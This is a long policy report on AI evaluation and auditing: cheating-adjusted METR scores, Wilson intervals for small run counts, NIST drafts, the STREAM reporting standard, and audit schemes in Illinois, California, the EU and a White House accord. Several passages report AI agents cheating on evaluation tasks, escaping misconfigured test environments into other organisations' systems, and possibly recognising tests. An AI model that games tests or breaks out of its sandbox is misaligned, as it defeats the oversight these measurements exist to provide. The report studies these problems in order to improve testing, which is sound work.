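None of the three treatments is obviously correct. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure may make the model look weaker than it is. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two teams could get different results even if they agreed on the scoring rule. The best remedy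 is for testers to report how often the model cheated and the result under each treatment, as METR did.

METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR published this reasoning, so readers can disagree with it. A report that gave only "11.3 hours" would have looked more precise but been much less informative.

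An easier question format can hide a newer model's improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test about solving laboratory problems, on which OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI ran the test, so OpenAI had no standard to follow.

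### What ten runs can establish

UK AISI reported that one version of a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs and a later version in 6 of 10. If a regulator set a threshold at a 50% success rate, ten runs would be too few to establish that the first version is below it or that the second is above it.

A common way to show this is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded and *n* is the number of runs, the two ends of the interval are:

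(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 runs, *p* is 0.3 and the first part of the formula, p + z²/2n, is 0.492. The part after the ± sign is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The lower limit is therefore (0.492 − 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11%, and the upper limit is (0.492 + 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 60%. The same steps for 6 successes in 10 runs give a range from about 31% to 83%.

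Both ranges include 50%, so either version could be above or below the threshold. The results also do not firmly establish that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined runs succeeded, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

The verdict therefore depends on a rule that the threshold alone does not supply.

| Rule | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
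|---|---|---|
| The observed rate decides | Below | Above |
| A model is above only if its whole interval is above 50% | Not shown to be above | Not shown to be above |
| A model counts as above unless its whole interval is below 50% | Treated as above | Treated as above |

The third rule is the most cautious and suits a severe danger, because under it weak evidence leads to more precautions. It also gives a developer a reason to pay for more runs. If the first version kept succeeding 30% of the time, 30 runs would be enough to place it below the threshold, with an interval from 17% to 48%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time is closer to the threshold, so a tester would need about 100 runs to put the whole interval above it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. Reading the transcripts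 to check for cheating would take more time and skill.

A clear result needs fewer runs. Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%. The simplest textbook formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the model could never fail. That is one reason to prefer Wilson's method for small samples.

The calculation accounts only for chance variation between runs on the same network. Ten thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of how often a model breaks into that network, but would show nothing about how it would do against another one.

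### NIST's drafts

NIST deals with this problem in AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of benchmark results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the document separates accuracy on the benchmark itself from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark is supposed to represent. Readers usually want to know the generalised accuracy, which is less certain because the chosen questions might be unusually easy or hard. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that can account for differences between questions, and tried them on the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

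The more general guide, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The guide is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for the technical staff of developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

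The draft's three parts cover deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark that measures it, setting up and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. DCOD's French-language article *Agents IA* (2026) gives some of the detail. Testers should record settings such as the reasoning effort. They can put canary strings (unique sequences of characters) into test material and later check whether a model has seen them in training. They should also limit the resources a model may use, for example to 500,000 tokens of input and output for an agent.

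A limit like this makes a comparison fairer, because no model can score higher just by using more computing power. But the limit can also make a model seem safer than it is. UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes what agents can do, and a well-funded attacker would not stop at 500,000 tokens. Testers who want to judge how dangerous a model is should report results at several limits.

NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot answer every question, and is now addressing other kinds of test. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help that a model gives a person beyond what they could already do. Guidance is overdue because an uplift trial requires choices that a benchmark does not, such as how much chemistry the participants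 know and whether the comparison group may search the internet.

In August NIST took a different approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment for an organisation's own purposes from a set of "events" and tools. A hospital could use it to test a system it plans to buy. But two hospitals that design different assessments can't easily compare their results, so the framework does little to help two testers get the same answer.

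The escapes from test environments in 2026 showed that standards also have to cover the safety of the test itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction during training or evaluation. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government.

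The international network of government testing institutes, now called NAAIMES, finished its own guide in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Agreement among the network's ten members is useful, but the guide (NAAIMES, 2026) is narrow. It covers automated evaluations and leaves out how to build a test, interpret the results and test safeguards. It also leaves out agents, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. Tests of agents caused most of the alarm in 2026, and for those the network refers readers to other documents, including NIST's unfinished draft and a protocol by METR.

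### A testing service with unpublished data

NIST has also begun to run tests under common rules. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that a programme NIST announced in July 2026 lets organisations supply their own data and tasks and see how leading models perform on them. Developers can submit models and compare them with others on the same measures. NIST keeps the test data private so that nobody can train a model on it.

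This arrangement settles several of the nine choices, because the same agency supplies the data, measures and scoring for every model. The first tasks are for models that handle both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the launch with renewed concern about testing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The connection is loose, because testing whether a model can interpret scientific images would not reveal whether it tries to escape. The programme is better seen as a trial of a method that NIST could later apply to more dangerous capabilities if developers agreed to take part.

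### STREAM and what developers report

For chemical and biological tests, outside researchers have written a detailed reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance:** what danger the test concerns, what result would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer.
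- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, who or what marks the answers, and how well the markers agree.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the test and how the researchers recruited them, or why a human comparison was not possible.
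- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

STREAM lets a developer leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This is a good answer to the objection that full reporting would help people make weapons. STREAM does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming, and it has no criterion on whether the developer could veto an outsider's report. METR volunteered that OpenAI had to approve its post about testing Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

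Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two researchers scored the reporting separately before all three authors discussed it, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment. Their overall results cover 23 criteria. Sixteen were met at least partly by one or more reports, but only eight were met in full by any report. No report met the other seven even in part. These included sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong.

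Individual tests met fewer of the criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Anthropic described a private 33-question test about biological weapons without giving an example question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

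Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and close on the other three. They disclose that their comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

All three companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the study doesn't show whether they would comply with the standard. The researchers also chose unusually open companies and had helped write the standard. The comparison needs repeating with reports from 2026. OpenAI's card for Astra includes biology thresholds, some based on human experts' scores, which suggests that reporting has improved a little.

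### Public benchmarks need repair

Even a well-reported score can be wrong if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the repaired program works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after having programmers screen the problems, and AI developers used it for years to advertise their models.

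In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of an AI coding benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

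The audit found faults in at least 82 problems, about a sixth of the set. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI looked only at problems that models tended to fail, and tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the problems that models passed. When models were weak, a few bad tests hardly affected the ranking. As models improved, the faulty problems made up more of the remaining failures, and a developer could gain a point if its model had memorised the answer that a bad test accepted.

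Human reviewers missed these faults, so screening a benchmark once is not enough. Someone has to collect reports of errors, publish corrected versions with new version numbers and say when people should stop using the test. OpenAI could find the errors because the test problems were public. Outsiders will be less likely to find mistakes in NIST's unpublished data.

### Who should write the standards

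NIST doesn't sell AI models, and it has experience writing documents that companies follow voluntarily. But it answers to an administration that has already stopped NIST's centre from publishing test results. NIST also said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, though people may be able to obtain them under disclosure laws. So readers of the final version will find it hard to tell which changes came from the companies whose models the document covers.

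Some groups published their comments themselves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks gets the same score as one that solves each task half the time, but only the first is predictable. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society organisations supported NIST's effort and wanted it to go further. Systems that pass these tests may make decisions that affect the organisations' members, and engineers are unlikely to think of everything that could go wrong for them.

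Formal standards bodies, including the international organisation ISO and those writing the EU's harmonised standards, seek agreement among many interested parties. Agreement gives the standards more authority, but reaching it takes time, and large companies can more easily afford to send staff to years of meetings. Evaluators can work faster. Staff of METR and SecureBio, who know from experience what developers leave out, helped write STREAM. Evaluators have interests too, since SecureBio designed the virology test that all three companies in the study used in some form.

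Developers know best how to get good performance from their own models, as OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 shows. They should share that knowledge and comment on draft standards in public, but they should not have the final say over tests used to decide whether they may need stronger safeguards. A sensible division of work would have evaluators write the first drafts and a public body settle disputes, publish its reasons and maintain the standards.

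The main objection to fixed standards is that they become outdated too quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, all within 2026. A law that set a pass mark on that benchmark in spring would have needed rewriting by autumn. Another objection is that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop, meaning they learn the test without learning the skill it is supposed to measure.

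Both points are strong arguments against writing particular tests and scores into law, but weaker ones against requirements to report the harness, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating, which were as useful for Astra as for GPT-5.5. Standards bodies can keep these reporting rules in a stable main text and list tests and thresholds in an annex that they revise several times a year. Reporting rules can also become a target, because a company could meet every criterion in STREAM by thoroughly describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so someone still has to judge the quality of the test.

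NIST's pace gives the objection some support. In the ten months after NIST released the draft of AI 800-2, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

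## Required audits and certificates

In many other industries, customers rely on certificates to know whether a company follows a published standard, and several governments now want something similar for AI. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, California is setting up a scheme to recognise auditors, and six companies have promised the White House to hire an auditor.

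### How a company gets a certificate

Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model described earlier, wants a certificate for the way it manages AI. It would probably use ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and internal checks it uses to govern its AI work. Certification follows much the same steps as it does for information security:

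1. A standards body writes requirements that an outsider can check.
2. An accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service, confirms that a certifier is competent and independent. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from July 2025, contains the requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI.
3. The certifier examines the company. Its auditors read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company has to deal with any serious failures before it can pass.
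4. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate lists the activities it covers, known as its scope, and usually expires after three years.
5. The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller check, called surveillance.
6. If the company stops meeting the standard or refuses access, the certifier can suspend the certificate and then withdraw it.

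The company chooses and pays its certifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there. Accreditation should limit lenient audits, because a certifier that passes companies too easily can lose its own approval. But an accreditation body that reads only the certifier's paperwork could miss this leniency, so it also needs to watch some audits.

### What a certificate can say about a model

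In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited certifier had found that its AI management system met ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers Anthropic's procedures and is not an assessment of Claude. A company can have a sound process for managing risk and still set up a test badly, and in 2026 Claude models got out of misconfigured tests and into other organisations' systems. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company decide which of the standard's 38 listed controls apply, as long as it justifies leaving the others out.

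Certifying a model would resemble certifying an electrical plug, where a laboratory tests a sample and assumes the rest are the same. A model is easier to certify in one respect, because every copy of a given version has identical weights. But people use those copies with different prompts, tools and safeguards, and any of these can change what the model does.

A careful certificate for Larch might state that a named version, with its filters on, failed to break into a particular simulated network in 60 attempts on a named date. It would also have to give the harness and the computing budget. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 60 attempts is 0% to about 6%, so the result is consistent with a true success rate of 5%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would almost certainly get in.

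The certificate could not establish that Larch was safe, that it would fail with better tools or that next month's version would behave the same way. It also could not rule out that Larch had recognised the test. Certificates are better suited to things that change slowly and that auditors can inspect directly, such as who can copy the model's weights.

### Six schemes compared

In most of the existing schemes, the company chooses its own auditor.

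| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor examines | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with disclosure rules | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Risks of an AI system or model | The state's criteria for auditors, but no audit findings | None for developers; auditors can lose their designation |
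| California AB 1405 | The company under audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor's details, but not its report | Removal of the auditor from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| EU code of practice | The developer chooses; the parties settle payment | Large-scale risks of a general-purpose model | Summaries where needed; the AI Office receives more | None under the code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
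| EU conformity assessment | The provider checks itself or pays an outside body | A high-risk system's documents and quality management | For many systems, an entry in a public database | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | The developer | Whether internal controls work | Nothing | None |

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53 must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the audit requirement the Act's most significant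 departure from the laws in California and New York.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with one section of the Act. The duties in that section are much like those in SB 53 and include publishing a safety framework and making truthful statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit does not have to cover it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the Act requires it to cover only the one section.

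The auditor does not have to run a model either. As in California, the company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak framework. But an audit could catch a company that skipped its own tests. It could also have helped settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report itself, the company can still redact it to protect things like trade secrets and security. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, may therefore have to investigate or go to court to find out what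 the company removed.

A company can be fined for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework, but not merely for receiving a critical report or not following the auditor's recommendations. A critical report could still give the attorney general evidence for a case. Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if companies move their frankest discussions of risk into privileged documents, auditors will learn less.

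Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but no agreed equivalent exists for judging whether a frontier developer has managed catastrophic risks properly. Illinois does not license the auditors or approve them in advance. The first audits may therefore differ a lot in depth, and readers will have to rely on each report's description of its method.

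A developer could satisfy the Act by following a federal rule if Illinois designates that rule as equivalent. The rule would have to require independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's. The White House accord does not require incident reporting, so it would not qualify.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. The signed text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.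 Designated auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but their fees may not depend on the result. They will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an advocacy group, as the bill's source. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the original bill would have had private bodies certify AI systems, and certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission with one set of standards for legal compliance and a higher one for safety. The signed law has no commission and no automatic protection from liability. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says it created a "voluntary flexible framework".

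Under the final text of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the subject of the audit at the audited company. Their reports must list anything they could not assess and any important gaps in their access, so an auditor who had only black-box access would have to say so if it limited the audit.

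The registry requires auditors to supply information but not to pass an examination, so it is not a licence. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of the bill, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was concerned that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were expensive.

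California's conflict-of-interest rule is broader than Illinois's. It covers any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, while Illinois forbids only a "financial interest in the other party". Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might be allowed in Illinois if a court took "financial interest" to mean ownership, but it would be much harder to defend under California's wording.

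Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California is building such a system but does not require frontier audits. A developer could partly address this mismatch by hiring a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit. Illinois could encourage this by announcing that it would treat the designation as evidence of competence.

### The EU code and conformity assessment

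The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to requiring an outside test of the model itself. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators examine a model's systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, including its reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, whereas an Illinois auditor has no explicit right to either.

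A developer can release a model without the required evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This exception has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparisons with its older models. The second is when the developer has searched early and still found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because there are few evaluators, developers could use this exception often.

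Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can propose another way to meet them. The Act sets the fines and gives the AI Office its own power to test models.

The EU has a separate procedure, conformity assessment, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. These rules do not apply yet. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider will do the assessment itself. It will check its quality management and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. A CE mark on recruitment software may therefore mean that only the provider has assessed it.

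Outside checks are required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need them under other safety laws. For these, a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, examines the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to four or five years, depending on the product. The provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Self-assessment is easier to justify for thousands of modest office tools than for a few frontier models, because outside bodies could not examine all those tools quickly and authorities can still inspect suspicious ones after they go on sale.

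### The White House accord and what followed

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers of control, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

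The document is one page long. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document names no auditors, supervising agency or certification process and carries no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no single testing method. The auditor has to report to the board but not to the public, so outsiders may never learn that a company's controls failed. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

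The administration has since tried to set deadlines for the promises. The Super Intelligence Force first met in mid-October, and its chair, Jay Clayton, said it set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force also asked the president's science advisers to examine cyber risks, biosecurity and control of models. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton then called the government "the cop on the beat" and said the force was considering mandatory incident reports. He was responding partly to a report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

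Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

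A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. A good auditor could help spot gaps in the draft, but an auditor that helps design the controls should not then judge whether they are adequate. AB 1405 forbids this kind of conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be able to count evaluators they already work with as auditors. In that case, hiring one would change little, and the board committees might be the more useful part of the accord.

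### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose going further than certification. Governments would set the outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write detailed rules, run tests and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check whether each regulator's clients achieved the required outcomes, and could take away its licence if they didn't.

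This would give private organizations much more power than the schemes above, because a private regulator would write the rules as well as check compliance. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write good technical rules for AI. CAISI's trouble with salaries supports this, as do the ten months NIST has spent on one guide since publishing its draft. A private regulator could pay more and revise its tests whenever a new model made them useless.

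Critics worry that regulators would compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage investments whose issuers were paying them. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but a regulator of frontier AI might have only one or two clients, and losing a client could ruin it. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if no other regulator could take over.

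A deeper problem is that the government would judge regulators by results, but the worst results should be extremely rare. Suppose it allowed at most one catastrophe per 100 years of a developer's operation. Five developers working for ten years would provide only 50 years of evidence. If catastrophes happened independently, a regulator that allowed twice the permitted risk would still have about a 37% chance of getting through the decade without one. Officials would have to judge the regulator on near misses and test results instead, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to save them from hiring.

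Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model to study how governments might pay private regulators. They found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour could discourage them from developing better methods, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators look. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught. These findings come only from a model, and the government would still have to discover what the regulator had missed.

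The draft Great American AI Act borrows the idea of licensing auditors, but they could only make recommendations. This is a sensible place to start because the government can learn which auditors do good work before it lets any of them write binding rules.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Some Boeing employees had this authority when the company developed the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people in total.

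Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the lower figure. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS and that the FAA had supervised the company poorly.

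Officials did not adequately re-examine the system after it changed, so they judged a weaker version than the one that went into service. Delegation made this failure more likely because Boeing paid some of the people who represented the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited by the committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Aircraft makers need to do some of the certification work because their engineers know the designs best and the FAA could not examine every part. AI developers also know their own models best. But a developer that adds tools to a model or retrains it after an outside test could repeat Boeing's mistake if it doesn't tell the auditor. The auditor needs a full list of changes and should decide for itself which ones require further review.

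### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

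PIP had an adequate standard to meet and an outside certifier, TÜV, that could withdraw its approval. TÜV's surveillance failed because it looked at the procedures PIP chose to show it and never checked what went into the product. The court held that EU law gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced audits of makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years.

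An AI developer could deceive an auditor in a similar way by supplying a safer version of its model than the one customers use. The auditor can check for this fairly easily by calculating a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters a file) of the weights it tested and comparing it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. It would also have to check the filters separately and make sure the company had not staged the comparison. SB 315 gives auditors access to the necessary materials, but they should also insist on surprise visits and samples of the model in use, which the bill does not mention.

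### When the model changes before the next audit

According to a 2026 table by Epoch AI, the median leading model stays at the top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change roughly seven times between yearly audits. The number would be lower if a few long stays made the average time at the top longer than the median.

The delay is longer for the report's readers. An auditor in Illinois might finish collecting evidence on 1 March and take eight weeks to write it up. If the developer then uses its full 30 days, the report appears about 12 weeks after the evidence was collected, and the lead may have changed once or twice by then. Readers would have to rely on that report until the next one, which on the same schedule would appear a year later. By then the evidence would be about 64 weeks old, enough time for the lead to change about nine times.

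These changes involve several companies, but an audit covers only one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a yearly audit of OpenAI would span about five releases.

This is a serious objection to certifying a model for a year, but a weaker one to auditing procedures, since a company can use the same rules for access, monitoring and approval through several releases. Procedures change too, though. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's controls in June, the approval would have come before the company dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

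One reply is to start a new audit when something important changes instead of once a year. The trigger might be a large rise in measured capability, access to new tools, weaker safeguards, wider internal use or a serious incident. The auditor would examine only what the change affected, which would cost less than repeating the full audit. The EU already requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and Cooley reports that Vietnam requires tests of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

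Illinois requires a developer to publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, but requires audits only annually. The developer defines "substantial modification" in its own framework. A developer trying to meet a launch date has a reason to call a large change small, so a rule that triggers an audit when a model changes should rely on things the auditor can measure, such as additional training or a jump in test scores.

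Small changes can also add up without setting off any trigger. Continuous auditing deals with this by giving the auditor permanent access to logs, test results and records of changes. METR's team at Anthropic has something close to this, though under an agreement with the company rather than a law. Permanent access costs more and can make auditors too friendly with the staff they check. Rotating some of the auditors each year would help, but new auditors need time to learn the company's systems, and few are available.

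A certificate could also expire automatically when the developer replaces the model or removes a safeguard the certificate covers. The developer would then have a commercial reason to call the auditor before making the change. For urgent security fixes, the developer could make the change at once and have the auditor check it within a few days.

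## Effects on legal certainty

Legal certainty means that people can know a rule in advance, foresee how officials will apply it and challenge a decision they think is wrong. A strict rule such as a speed limit can provide plenty of legal certainty, while a lenient one provides little if officials can change it without notice. The table applies these three criteria to the main arrangements for AI models.

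| Arrangement | Can a developer know the rule? | Can it foresee how officials will apply it? | Can it challenge a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes; the company writes the thresholds itself | Mostly, though wording can be open to dispute, as with GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes; the attorney general has to go to court |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Yes | Partly; auditors have no agreed standard for judging catastrophic risk | Yes for a fine; the Act sets no appeal against a critical audit |
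| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes; the Act and the code of practice are public | Partly; the Commission has some discretion over which models carry the strictest duties | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| Executive Order 14409 | Partly; the threshold is secret and the framework unpublished | No | Not under the order |
| US export-control letter | No; the letter is the first notice | No | Only on narrow grounds |

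Britain is missing from the table because developers there have no duty to submit models for testing. The two arrangements that do worst are both US federal ones, although the federal government says it doesn't license AI models.

### A secret threshold in a voluntary scheme

Suppose officials tell the developer of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, that Executive Order 14409 covers the model. The developer still can't compare that result with a rival's or find out how much less capable Larch would have to be to fall outside the order.

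Under section 5(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Most executive orders contain this provision, but it matters more here because developers might want to enforce the order's time limit. If officials kept Larch for 45 days instead of 30, its developer could not sue them for breaking the order. It would have to sue under another law, such as one protecting trade secrets if an official leaked them.

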